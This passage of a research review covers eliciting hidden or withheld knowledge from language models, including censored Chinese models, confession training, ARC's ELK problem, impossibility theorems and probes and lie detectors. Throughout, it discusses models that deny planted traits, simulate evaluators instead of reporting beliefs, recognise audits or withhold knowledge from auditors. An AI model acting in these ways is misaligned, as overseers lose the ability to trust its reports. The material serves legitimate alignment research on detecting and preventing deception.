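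Despite that large improvement, the fine-tuned model still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. An auditor who didn't have the reference facts and took a majority vote among the ten answers would reach a false conclusion about one fact in five. Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are honest, because training can make a model repeat the same falsehood.

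Casademunt and colleagues tried the two most effective black-box methods, examples and document completion, on three much larger Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 77 with examples and to 83 with document completion. Document completion also cut the share of its answers containing a falsehood from 38% to 6%. The model's reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking various factual questions, which seemed to make it more willing to answer the sensitive one. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 27 to 50 with examples and to 76 with document completion. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 27 to 75 with examples. Greater capability didn't make these models harder to question, though their developers may never have trained them to resist these methods.

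Document completion also shows why role-play needs care. The document presents a censored answer, then introduces an unbiased AI system about to give a better one. The model then writes its version of what an unbiased system would say. Qwen3-32B's completions often included falsehoods too, but presented them as what a censored system would say. The larger models tended to state the true facts first and then invent further questions and answers. An auditor who copied every statement from such a document would mix fiction with the answer.

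### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A model can reveal that an answer is false without giving the true one. The Qwen3 models did this when Casademunt and colleagues showed them their own answers, presented as another model's work. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds, was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same answers. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed. These were probably the hardest to judge, so scores might be lower on a full set of answers.

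This method could help with the false denials in the running example. The auditor needed a limit on how many of the 500 noes conceal a yes. Suppose 100 of them do, and the model judges its noes as accurately as Qwen3-32B judged its answers. It would flag about 81 of the false denials and 33 of the 400 honest noes, or 114 in total. An auditor who knew the two rates could work backwards:

(114/500 − 0.083) / (0.809 − 0.083) = 0.20

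That gives 100 false denials. Unlike an expert's check, the model's own judgement should flag only answers it doesn't believe. The two rates are the weak point because they come from political questions. The method also fails if the model has a stake in the verdict. A model whose goal is to get its programs approved has the same reason to defend a "no" that appears to come from someone else.

Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased works less well. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy fell to 75%, mainly because it reported faults in 27% of its truthful answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34%, worse than guessing. It reported a fault after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. The 52% is imprecise because the model gave few truthful answers, but its reports of faults were clearly not evidence that its answers were false.

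### Training a model to confess

Developers can try to train models to confess more reliably. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes 2025 work in which OpenAI trained models to add a separate confession after the main answer. OpenAI rewarded the confession for honesty, independently of how well the model had done the task. A model that took a forbidden shortcut could therefore keep its reward for the result and earn another for admitting the shortcut. When the trained models misbehaved, they failed to confess in only a small share of cases.

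This removes one reason to hide misconduct, but someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest. In a programming task, the code may show that the model took a shortcut, but there is no comparable evidence of whether the model privately considers a program flawed. If the judge can't tell whether a confession is true, training may reward confessions that are merely convincing, as in the example of Bob and the ice cream.

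Training a model to be honest in easy cases may make it more honest in harder ones. *Split Personality Training* cites self-report fine-tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple questions and answers. The models then also became more likely to admit hidden aims, even when questioned under adversarial conditions. If this holds in general, training models to admit mistakes that developers can check might also make them honest about aims that developers have no way to verify. The same paper objects that training a model to confess changes the weights it uses for all its other work, which could make it worse at that work.

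Models confess much less reliably when they have been trained specifically not to. Prasanna and colleagues questioned 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different planted trait, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Earlier researchers had trained all 14 to deny their traits. The models admitted their traits in about 4%, 7% and 22% of answers under three prompts, with the highest rate under the most direct prompt. The lower rates are hard to distinguish from the rate at which the ordinary model made up confessions.

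A denial may also be sincere. Another set of models had the same planted traits but was trained not to confess by a different method. These models confessed in at most 1% of answers, even under the most direct prompt. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that they had lost much of their awareness of the traits. Cooney and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model most often used for such experiments, is unreliable when it reports on itself.

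### Planted secrets, censorship and a system's own aims

A method that draws out planted secrets may fail on a model that withholds something for another reason, such as censorship. Having the model write as the user was the best method for all three planted secrets, but on the censored Qwen3 models it scored lower than no intervention. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was almost always still censored.

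Planted secrets may also be shallower than they seem. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the gender models from the earlier study used their supposed belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The model that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed a man 23% of the time. Their own models, which reason in writing before they answer, did better, with the stronger version acting on its planted belief 78% of the time. In one example, it reasoned that the user was female and used feminine forms in a French translation, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

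Censorship is a more natural test, but in both experiments the withholding appears to be only a trained habit. A system that protects an aim of its own could respond differently to each new method. If the auditor writes the start of the system's reply so that a refusal no longer fits, the system can continue with a plausible lie. If it recognises the examples or the odd document as part of an audit, it can answer as the auditor hopes. The correction for false yeses described at the start of this section would then fail too, because the system could react to the same opening differently for programs it has already discussed and programs it wants to hide.

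In both experiments, the questioner also knew roughly what to look for. The auditor in the planted-secret experiment knew that the secret was a word, an instruction or a gender, and Casademunt and colleagues knew which subjects were censored. An auditor who doesn't know what a system is hiding must first work out what to ask. Some systems also limit the methods available. Qwen3-VL-8B always reasons before it answers, which made starting its reply for it less effective.

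An auditor therefore learns more when a method succeeds than when it fails. If a new way of asking leads the model to describe a specific flaw and give an input that makes the program fail, the auditor can check this by running the program, no matter whether the model was being honest, playing a part or following a pattern. If the model still denies that there is a flaw after the auditor has tried every method, it may be honest, it may not know about the flaw, or it may be better at withholding than any model in these experiments.

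## Training a system to report what it knows

Besides changing the questions it asks a finished model, a developer could train a system to report what it knows by rewarding honest answers. But people can reward only answers they can check. For other questions, the developer has to hope that the system applies what it learned from the checkable ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published a report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. The report's title gave the problem its name, which researchers now usually shorten to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a system represents or uses but that the people questioning it can't observe directly.

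### The diamond and the camera

The report describes an imaginary high-security building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and machines. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

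Most of the useful plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge a plan by its video. If the video shows the diamond in place, the plan may have stopped a thief, or it may have swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The search selects plans whose videos look good, so it can pick one that involves tampering even though nobody designed the system to deceive.

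The predictor has to take the tampering into account. Suppose it predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left, because a screen is in front of the lens. Something in its calculation must represent the screen, or the prediction would be wrong. In that sense, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases, where the question is about something concrete, a feature of the system's computation reliably tracks the answer, and the system makes better predictions because of that feature.

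Extra cameras would help only until the system found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues propose instead to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the theft worked.

### Two reporters with the same score

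The simplest way to train the reporter is to use situations in which people are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would answer every question correctly in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person's might record whether the diamond is in the building, in a robber's pack or out of the country.

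The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds where the predictor places the diamond, works out that this location is inside a robber's pack, and reports this. The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and answers with what a person would conclude from them. If the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

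The auditor with 1,000 programs would face the same problem. Suppose experts can reliably judge 600 of them, and the auditor trains a reporter on their verdicts. The model's beliefs about these 600 are also correct. Of the other 400, which are too difficult for the experts, the model considers 300 flawed, but the experts would find a flaw in only 120.

| | Correct answers in training | Yes answers on the other 400 programs |
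|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 600 of 600 | 300 |
| Human simulator | 600 of 600 | 120 |

The auditor can't tell from the scores which reporter the training has produced, just as the counts of answers and refusals weren't enough to distinguish data set A from data set B. Adding more programs that the experts can judge wouldn't help, because both reporters would get those right too.

If the experts make mistakes, training can even favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose the experts always overlook one kind of memory error, and six of the 600 programs contain it. The simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 600, but the translator scores 594.

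Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would find the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words, but they worry that nothing guarantees this. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* remarks that when both reporters earn the same reward, the outcome could depend on inscrutable details or something like a coin flip.

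### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test possible solutions with a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method. The breaker then describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that would do as well as the translator. The builder can object that this scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the translator. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new method.

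One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the building, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits weakness 9, while someone watching the video checks for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward.

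The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter gets full marks in training but would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands, which the translator would report.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The counterexample is that training a system to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor had learned might therefore need far more computation than the predictor, and ARC is looking for a method that adds only a little to the computation used in training.

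Even giving people the predictor's own network might not be enough, because the network may contain no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues call matching such a network to human concepts "ontology identification". They considered it a crucial part of ELK, but couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

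If the two reporters give the same answers in training, the developer could look at how each one produces them. Training would then penalise some feature that the simulator has and the translator lacks, and so favour the reporter with the smaller penalty.

**Complexity** penalties may favour the translator over the simulator only while the predictor is fairly simple. The simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's variables and human concepts. But that mapping gets longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger, and the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" in those terms could be longer than a description of how a person thinks.

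Penalising **computation time** might work better, because the simulator has to reason through the whole video to answer one question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. The breaker offers a similar counterexample. In a predictor with 10 trillion variables, looking up an answer could mean reading a great many of them, while simulating a person might be quick if the training cases were easy. Christiano and colleagues found this less convincing than the earlier counterexamples, because the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, so sufficiently hard training cases might give it a lasting advantage.

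A third penalty would apply to reporters that use **late steps** in the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out the theft before the video, so the translator can answer once the theft is established, while the simulator has to wait for the video. The breaker responds with a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, people are already certain to think the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not go ahead. A reporter can therefore finish before the translator, and incur a smaller penalty, by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to think it is.

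In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better methods. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several entrants suggested penalising a reporter if another model could use its internal calculations to predict what people believe. This should penalise the simulator, which contains a model of human beliefs. But a scrambled version of the simulator could give the same answers through calculations that are useless for anything else. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, even the scrambled version could be simpler than the translator.

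Another entry proposed penalising abrupt changes in a system's answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the translator gives almost the same answers, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would therefore favour the translator, provided that the predictor represents similar events in similar ways. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes the meaning while barely changing the representation, so the translator's answers would also change abruptly.

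Comparing answers across many situations might also expose a simulator, for example if it reports tampering in one case but not in an almost identical case where the evidence is harder to see. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might make honesty the easiest strategy to compute.

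### Worst cases and typical cases

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues report that people who are optimistic about AI safety often expect ELK to be easy in practice. Some expect that a system trained on questions people can answer will stay honest on harder ones, and that the predictors in the counterexamples will never exist. Others expect that developers can rely for a while on weaker systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece, and use those systems to find a better method.

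The report gives several reasons for studying worst cases anyway. A method that works on systems of roughly human ability might fail soon after systems surpass that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Researchers can also test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. The report accepts that real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but says it would be strange if a method worked on real networks and failed on a Bayes net.

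These are good reasons to distrust a method that has a known counterexample, but weak evidence that any particular system simulates its evaluators, because nobody knows how common the predictors in the counterexamples are. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### A formal version of the problem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, defined the informal game mathematically. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram contains chance variables that describe the world, decisions that the AI system makes, and a utility, which is the reward the system receives in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system has that variable's value when it decides.

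Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather:

| Variable | Meaning | Arrows lead to it from |
|---|---|---|
| S | Whether the sun was shining | Nothing |
| M₁, M₂, M₃ | Measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed | S |
| Q | The question | Nothing |
| D | The system's answer | The measurements and Q |
| U | The reward | The measurements, Q and D |

There is no arrow from S to U. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't reward the system for reporting it correctly. They can reward correct answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, and they hope the system will also give its own best guess about sunshine.

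Friedl and colleagues define that best guess using two diagrams, one for how the world works and one for how the system believes it works. The honest answer Y is the value of S with the highest probability in the system's own diagram, given what it observes:

Y = the value s that maximises P_system(S = s | observations)

If the system gives sunshine a probability of 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, its honest answer is that the sun was shining, even if it was actually foggy.

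The diagrams also describe changes in conditions. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward under every such change. If the reward depends on the wind at a second station, a robustly capable system that learned the gauge had jammed would stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

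### Rewarding truth to get honesty

Developers can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. Where they know the facts, they can reward true answers, which also encourages honesty. For example, if a correct weather forecast scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, a system that thinks sunshine is 60% likely, and rain and fog 20% each, expects to score 0.6 by answering "sunshine" and 0.2 by giving either other answer. It therefore does best by honestly reporting what it thinks is most likely, although that answer will sometimes be false.

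Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers and true answers are always the same. The observations must settle what the true answer is, and the system must be capable enough. The proof builds on earlier work by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that a system which does nearly as well as possible under every change in conditions must have a nearly correct model of the causes in its environment. Let δ be the expected reward that the system loses through imperfect decisions. Its probabilities are then wrong by at most some constant C times δ. As the observations settle the answer, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so:

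P_system(true answer | observations) ≥ 1 − Cδ

If Cδ is below 1/2, the system gives the true answer a probability above 1/2. The true answer is then the system's best guess, so the honest answer is true. For example, if C were 5, any δ below 0.1 would be enough.

The requirement that the observations determine the answer is hard to meet. Temperature, rainfall and wind don't show with certainty whether the sun was shining, so even a perfect system would sometimes be honestly wrong about it. The theorem also applies only when the answer affects nothing except the reward.

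Rewarding truth in this way works while the rewards last. Economists know many similar arrangements, such as the sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders in that auction do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them, but this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object. A chatbot in use gets no reward for an honest answer, so Friedl and colleagues define ELK as the problem of training a system that stays honest when no reward depends on it. Whether a system does so depends on how it generalises from its training.

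### What the theorems rule out

Often, an evaluator, which may be a person or a program, has to judge a system's answers without access to the truth. The system gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct, even if the system believes something else. It is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

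By Theorem 5.1, if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, from what the system observes, the evaluators' most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The proof uses a question on which the two differ. The reward depends on the verdict, so the best strategy is to give the most probable verdict. For example, the experts who always overlook a certain memory error make a learnable mistake. On the six programs that contain the error, an honest yes earns 0 and a dishonest no earns 1.

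Random mistakes by the experts are less harmful. If they missed the error in a random one out of ten cases, an honest yes would still earn 0.9 on average. Friedl and colleagues call a system honest only if every answer it gives is honest, so a system that lied only about those six programs would count as dishonest.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result in the paper's title. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and that the training method does not favour one system over another if both are robustly capable under the training conditions. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

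The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right during training, so both goals lead to the same answers, and a system that pursues either one perfectly earns the maximum reward. When the evaluator errs, the goals lead to different answers. An indifferent method might produce any system that earns the maximum reward in training, including one that aims to match the evaluator. In the auditor's case, that system would get all 600 training programs right and then call only 120 of the other 400 flawed.

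| Evaluator during training | Evaluator under other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes learnable mistakes | Any | Every robustly capable system gives some dishonest answers |
| Makes no mistakes | Makes some mistakes | Indifferent training may produce an evaluation simulator |
| Makes no mistakes | Makes no mistakes | Matching the evaluator is the same as telling the truth |

The theorem depends heavily on the paper's definition of "indifferent". A method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If training may produce any system with a perfect record, and an evaluation simulator has a perfect record, it follows directly that training may produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem adds a proof that perfect feedback doesn't rule out the simulator.

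The paper's abstract leaves out the condition of indifference and claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest system with certainty. But the theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that ordinary training, for reasons nobody has yet discovered, always produces the translator. Such training would use only feedback on behaviour and would produce an honest system every time. The theorem shows that the developers couldn't be certain of honesty just because the system had performed perfectly.

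In practice, Theorem 5.1 may be the more troubling result, because human reviewers have systematic blind spots. Developers can reduce the danger by leaving doubtful questions out of the training data, but only for the blind spots they know about.

### What remains possible

Theorem 5.2 doesn't give the probability that training will go wrong. It would hold even for a method that produced an honest system 99 times in 100, as long as the developers couldn't rule out the other case. The practical question is therefore how systems generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't.

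The gains from fine-tuning the Qwen3 models on unrelated honesty data, and from training other models to admit simple mistakes, are mildly encouraging. But the researchers knew the right answers, so the results don't show how a model answers questions that its evaluators can't answer themselves. A model that simulated a well-informed evaluator could have improved just as much.

Friedl and colleagues ran no experiments and ask others to study this kind of generalisation. A useful experiment would need evaluators who know less than the researchers. For instance, the researchers could train a model on junior reviewers' verdicts on easy programs, where every verdict is correct. They would then test it on harder programs in which they had planted flaws that junior reviewers miss. They would first have to establish that the model could detect these flaws. A model that reported them would be following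 its own knowledge, while one that passed the programs might be simulating the reviewers.

Developers can also base training feedback on a system's internal states. Two systems that give identical answers may calculate them differently, so this feedback could favour the honest one. The penalties in ARC's report are one example of this approach, and probes are another. A probe would have to distinguish what the system believes from what it expects the evaluator to believe, and these are the same on the training questions.

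Better evaluators would shrink the problem. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had to infer from irregularities in Uranus's orbit until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a new testing tool might let the experts judge 800 of the 1,000 programs instead of 600. Better tools would also reveal some blind spots in the existing verdicts. But Theorem 5.2 still applies if there are any conditions under which the evaluator would be wrong.

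All these results assume that the developers and the system use the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This sets aside ontology identification, the part of ELK that ARC focused on most. The assumption makes the impossibility theorem more striking, since training can produce a simulator even when translation would be trivial. But it limits Theorem 4.1, because if a system has no variable that corresponds to "diamond", it isn't clear what its honest answer to a question about the diamond would be.

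### ARC's work since the report

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that by the end of 2022 it would either have made significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or clearly understand why the problem was hard. It hasn't published a solution that works in the worst case. It shifted its attention from the reporter to the predictor, particularly to explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. In late 2022, it released a paper on estimating quantities by presuming that they are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and called this problem central to its approach to ELK.

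Christiano also published an essay that November connecting ELK with mechanistic anomaly detection, according to the index of posts in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If researchers could explain why the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, namely because there is one in the room, they could raise an alarm whenever it made that prediction for a different reason, such as a screen in front of the lens. They wouldn't need a reporter or a translation into human concepts.

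A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour by analysing its internal workings, instead of running it on many examples and assuming that other inputs will give similar results. That assumption fails when a simulator operates outside its training conditions.

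The post illustrates the difference with the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%. The alternative starts by presuming that even and odd are equally likely and that checking one number gives no information about another. The results then count only for the numbers checked, so the estimate stays at almost exactly 50%. If a pattern links the numbers, the estimate will be wrong until someone finds the pattern and includes it.

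ARC has methods of this kind that estimate the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling, at least on average over networks with random settings. Trained language models are far more complicated. A version of the scrambling problem from the prize contest also arises, since it may be possible to disguise a network so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works by studying it after training. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

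Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and set out the case for this programme in *Returning to ARC*. He argues that if researchers understood why a model's answers were right in training, they could predict when the answers would stop being right. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. This depends on two assumptions, that every regularity in a computation has an explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true, but gives the second less than even odds.

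He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI systems are broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's work as a backup for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

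## Reading the answer from internal states

The model's activations must somewhere represent what makes it add a safety check to some programs and not others, even if it never states the reason. If an auditor with white-box access could read that representation for the 400 refused programs, the refusals would hardly matter.

The numbers are hard to interpret because they have no labels. Researchers have several tools for working out what they mean, and each can fail in a different way.

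### Four tools

**The logit lens** borrows the model's own method of choosing words. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activations by a fixed table of numbers, W, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens does the same with the activations h of an earlier layer, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

word scores = W × h

If "overflow" scores highly while the model reads a program, the model may have noticed a memory error.

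**A sparse autoencoder** is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few ingredients from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the network for reproducing h accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and name it accordingly, such as "insecure code". The name is a guess, and the learned features may not include the one the auditor needs.

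**A linear probe** answers one particular question. The auditor records the model's activations on examples with known answers, and training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate yes from no:

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A simpler version sets w to the average activations for yes minus the average for no.

**An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, they add an activation vector v from the studied model to the oracle's own activations h, after scaling it to the same length:

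h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Each oracle was trained on about a million examples. It had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the planted-secret models that hint at a hidden word. Given activations recorded while these models responded to direct demands for the word, the oracle's answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. The word must therefore leave a trace in the activations during at least some refusals, although it had seemed to be missing from them. On the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, better than the earlier white-box tools (52%) but far below the best black-box methods.

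An oracle might just reconstruct the text that produced the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have read the text instead. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It answered correctly about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle can therefore read some facts that aren't in the text, but it misses most of them. It also often answers with little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

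*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) confirms that text reconstruction makes oracles hard to evaluate, and identifies faults in the original training data. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and training on text that the studied model wrote. Even a better oracle would not explain its answers, so the auditor would still have to decide whether to trust them.

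### Looking for truth without an answer key

Probes need examples with known answers, which an auditor lacks for the hardest questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without such examples in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researchers write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both. Because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe p to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

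L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. A probe could minimise this term by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Computing the loss does not require knowing the right answer.

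On ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one option, and probes trained with an answer key averaged 83.7%. The result most relevant to withheld answers comes from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model.

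The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better score, so no probe could score below 50%.

### Why the direction may not be a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect the word "not". On average they gave sentences without it a probability of at least 0.97, and sentences with it less than 0.04. Every pair contains exactly one "not", so these probabilities almost minimise the loss without indicating which sentence is true. This happened even though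 subtracting the averages should have prevented it.

A better adjustment might remove this particular error, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is more general. For any statement x and any property P, such as "is commonly believed", the rules of probability give:

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

Requiring probabilities to add up to one therefore can't single out truth. This example needs a probe that treats a sentence and its negation differently, as the probes that detected "not" did. A simpler example is a probe that tracks the opinions of a person who has one on every question. That person accepts exactly one statement from each pair, so the probe has a loss of zero even where the person is wrong. Such a probe would be another form of the evaluation simulator, represented as a direction in the activations.

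*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of prominence. The method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Another feature of the text may be more prominent than knowledge.

The probe's outputs also do not measure how confident the model is. Training pushes them towards 0 or 1 whatever the model's own degree of belief, because the loss is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

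### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test whether a probe can recover an answer that a model doesn't give, researchers need a model that knows the right answer and reliably gives a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models separately on each of 12 sets of questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

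The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either. On Bob's prompts, a probe that had learned to predict the output would give Bob's wrong answers.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probe closed:

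gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method, a probe trained with correct labels on pairs of statements, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. That figure is an average, and results varied widely, with the same method recovering only 40% of the gap on science questions.

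Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. This is plausible because the last layers prepare the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it does on the best layer.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. Its main attraction is that it can also learn from questions nobody can answer, but it recovered only 15% when the researchers included all the questions. In tests on the model Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts cut the method's result from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

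The researchers also built an alarm that learned the normal pattern of probe outputs from Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An auditor could use such an alarm to choose which of the 500 noes to examine, although it doesn't supply the missing answer.

### New kinds of lie

Recent work has moved from recovering answers to detecting lies. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* points out that researchers often validate lie-detection probes on data that closely resemble the training data. The probes perform much worse on lies that differ from those in the training data.

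Cooney and colleagues compared several lie detectors on two kinds of model. Some models had instructions in their prompt to lie about facts they could state correctly. Others were planted-secret models, which had been trained to conceal a behaviour or belief. One detector, a probe from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads the activations during the answer. Another reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. A third looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions that follow the answer. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50.

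| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
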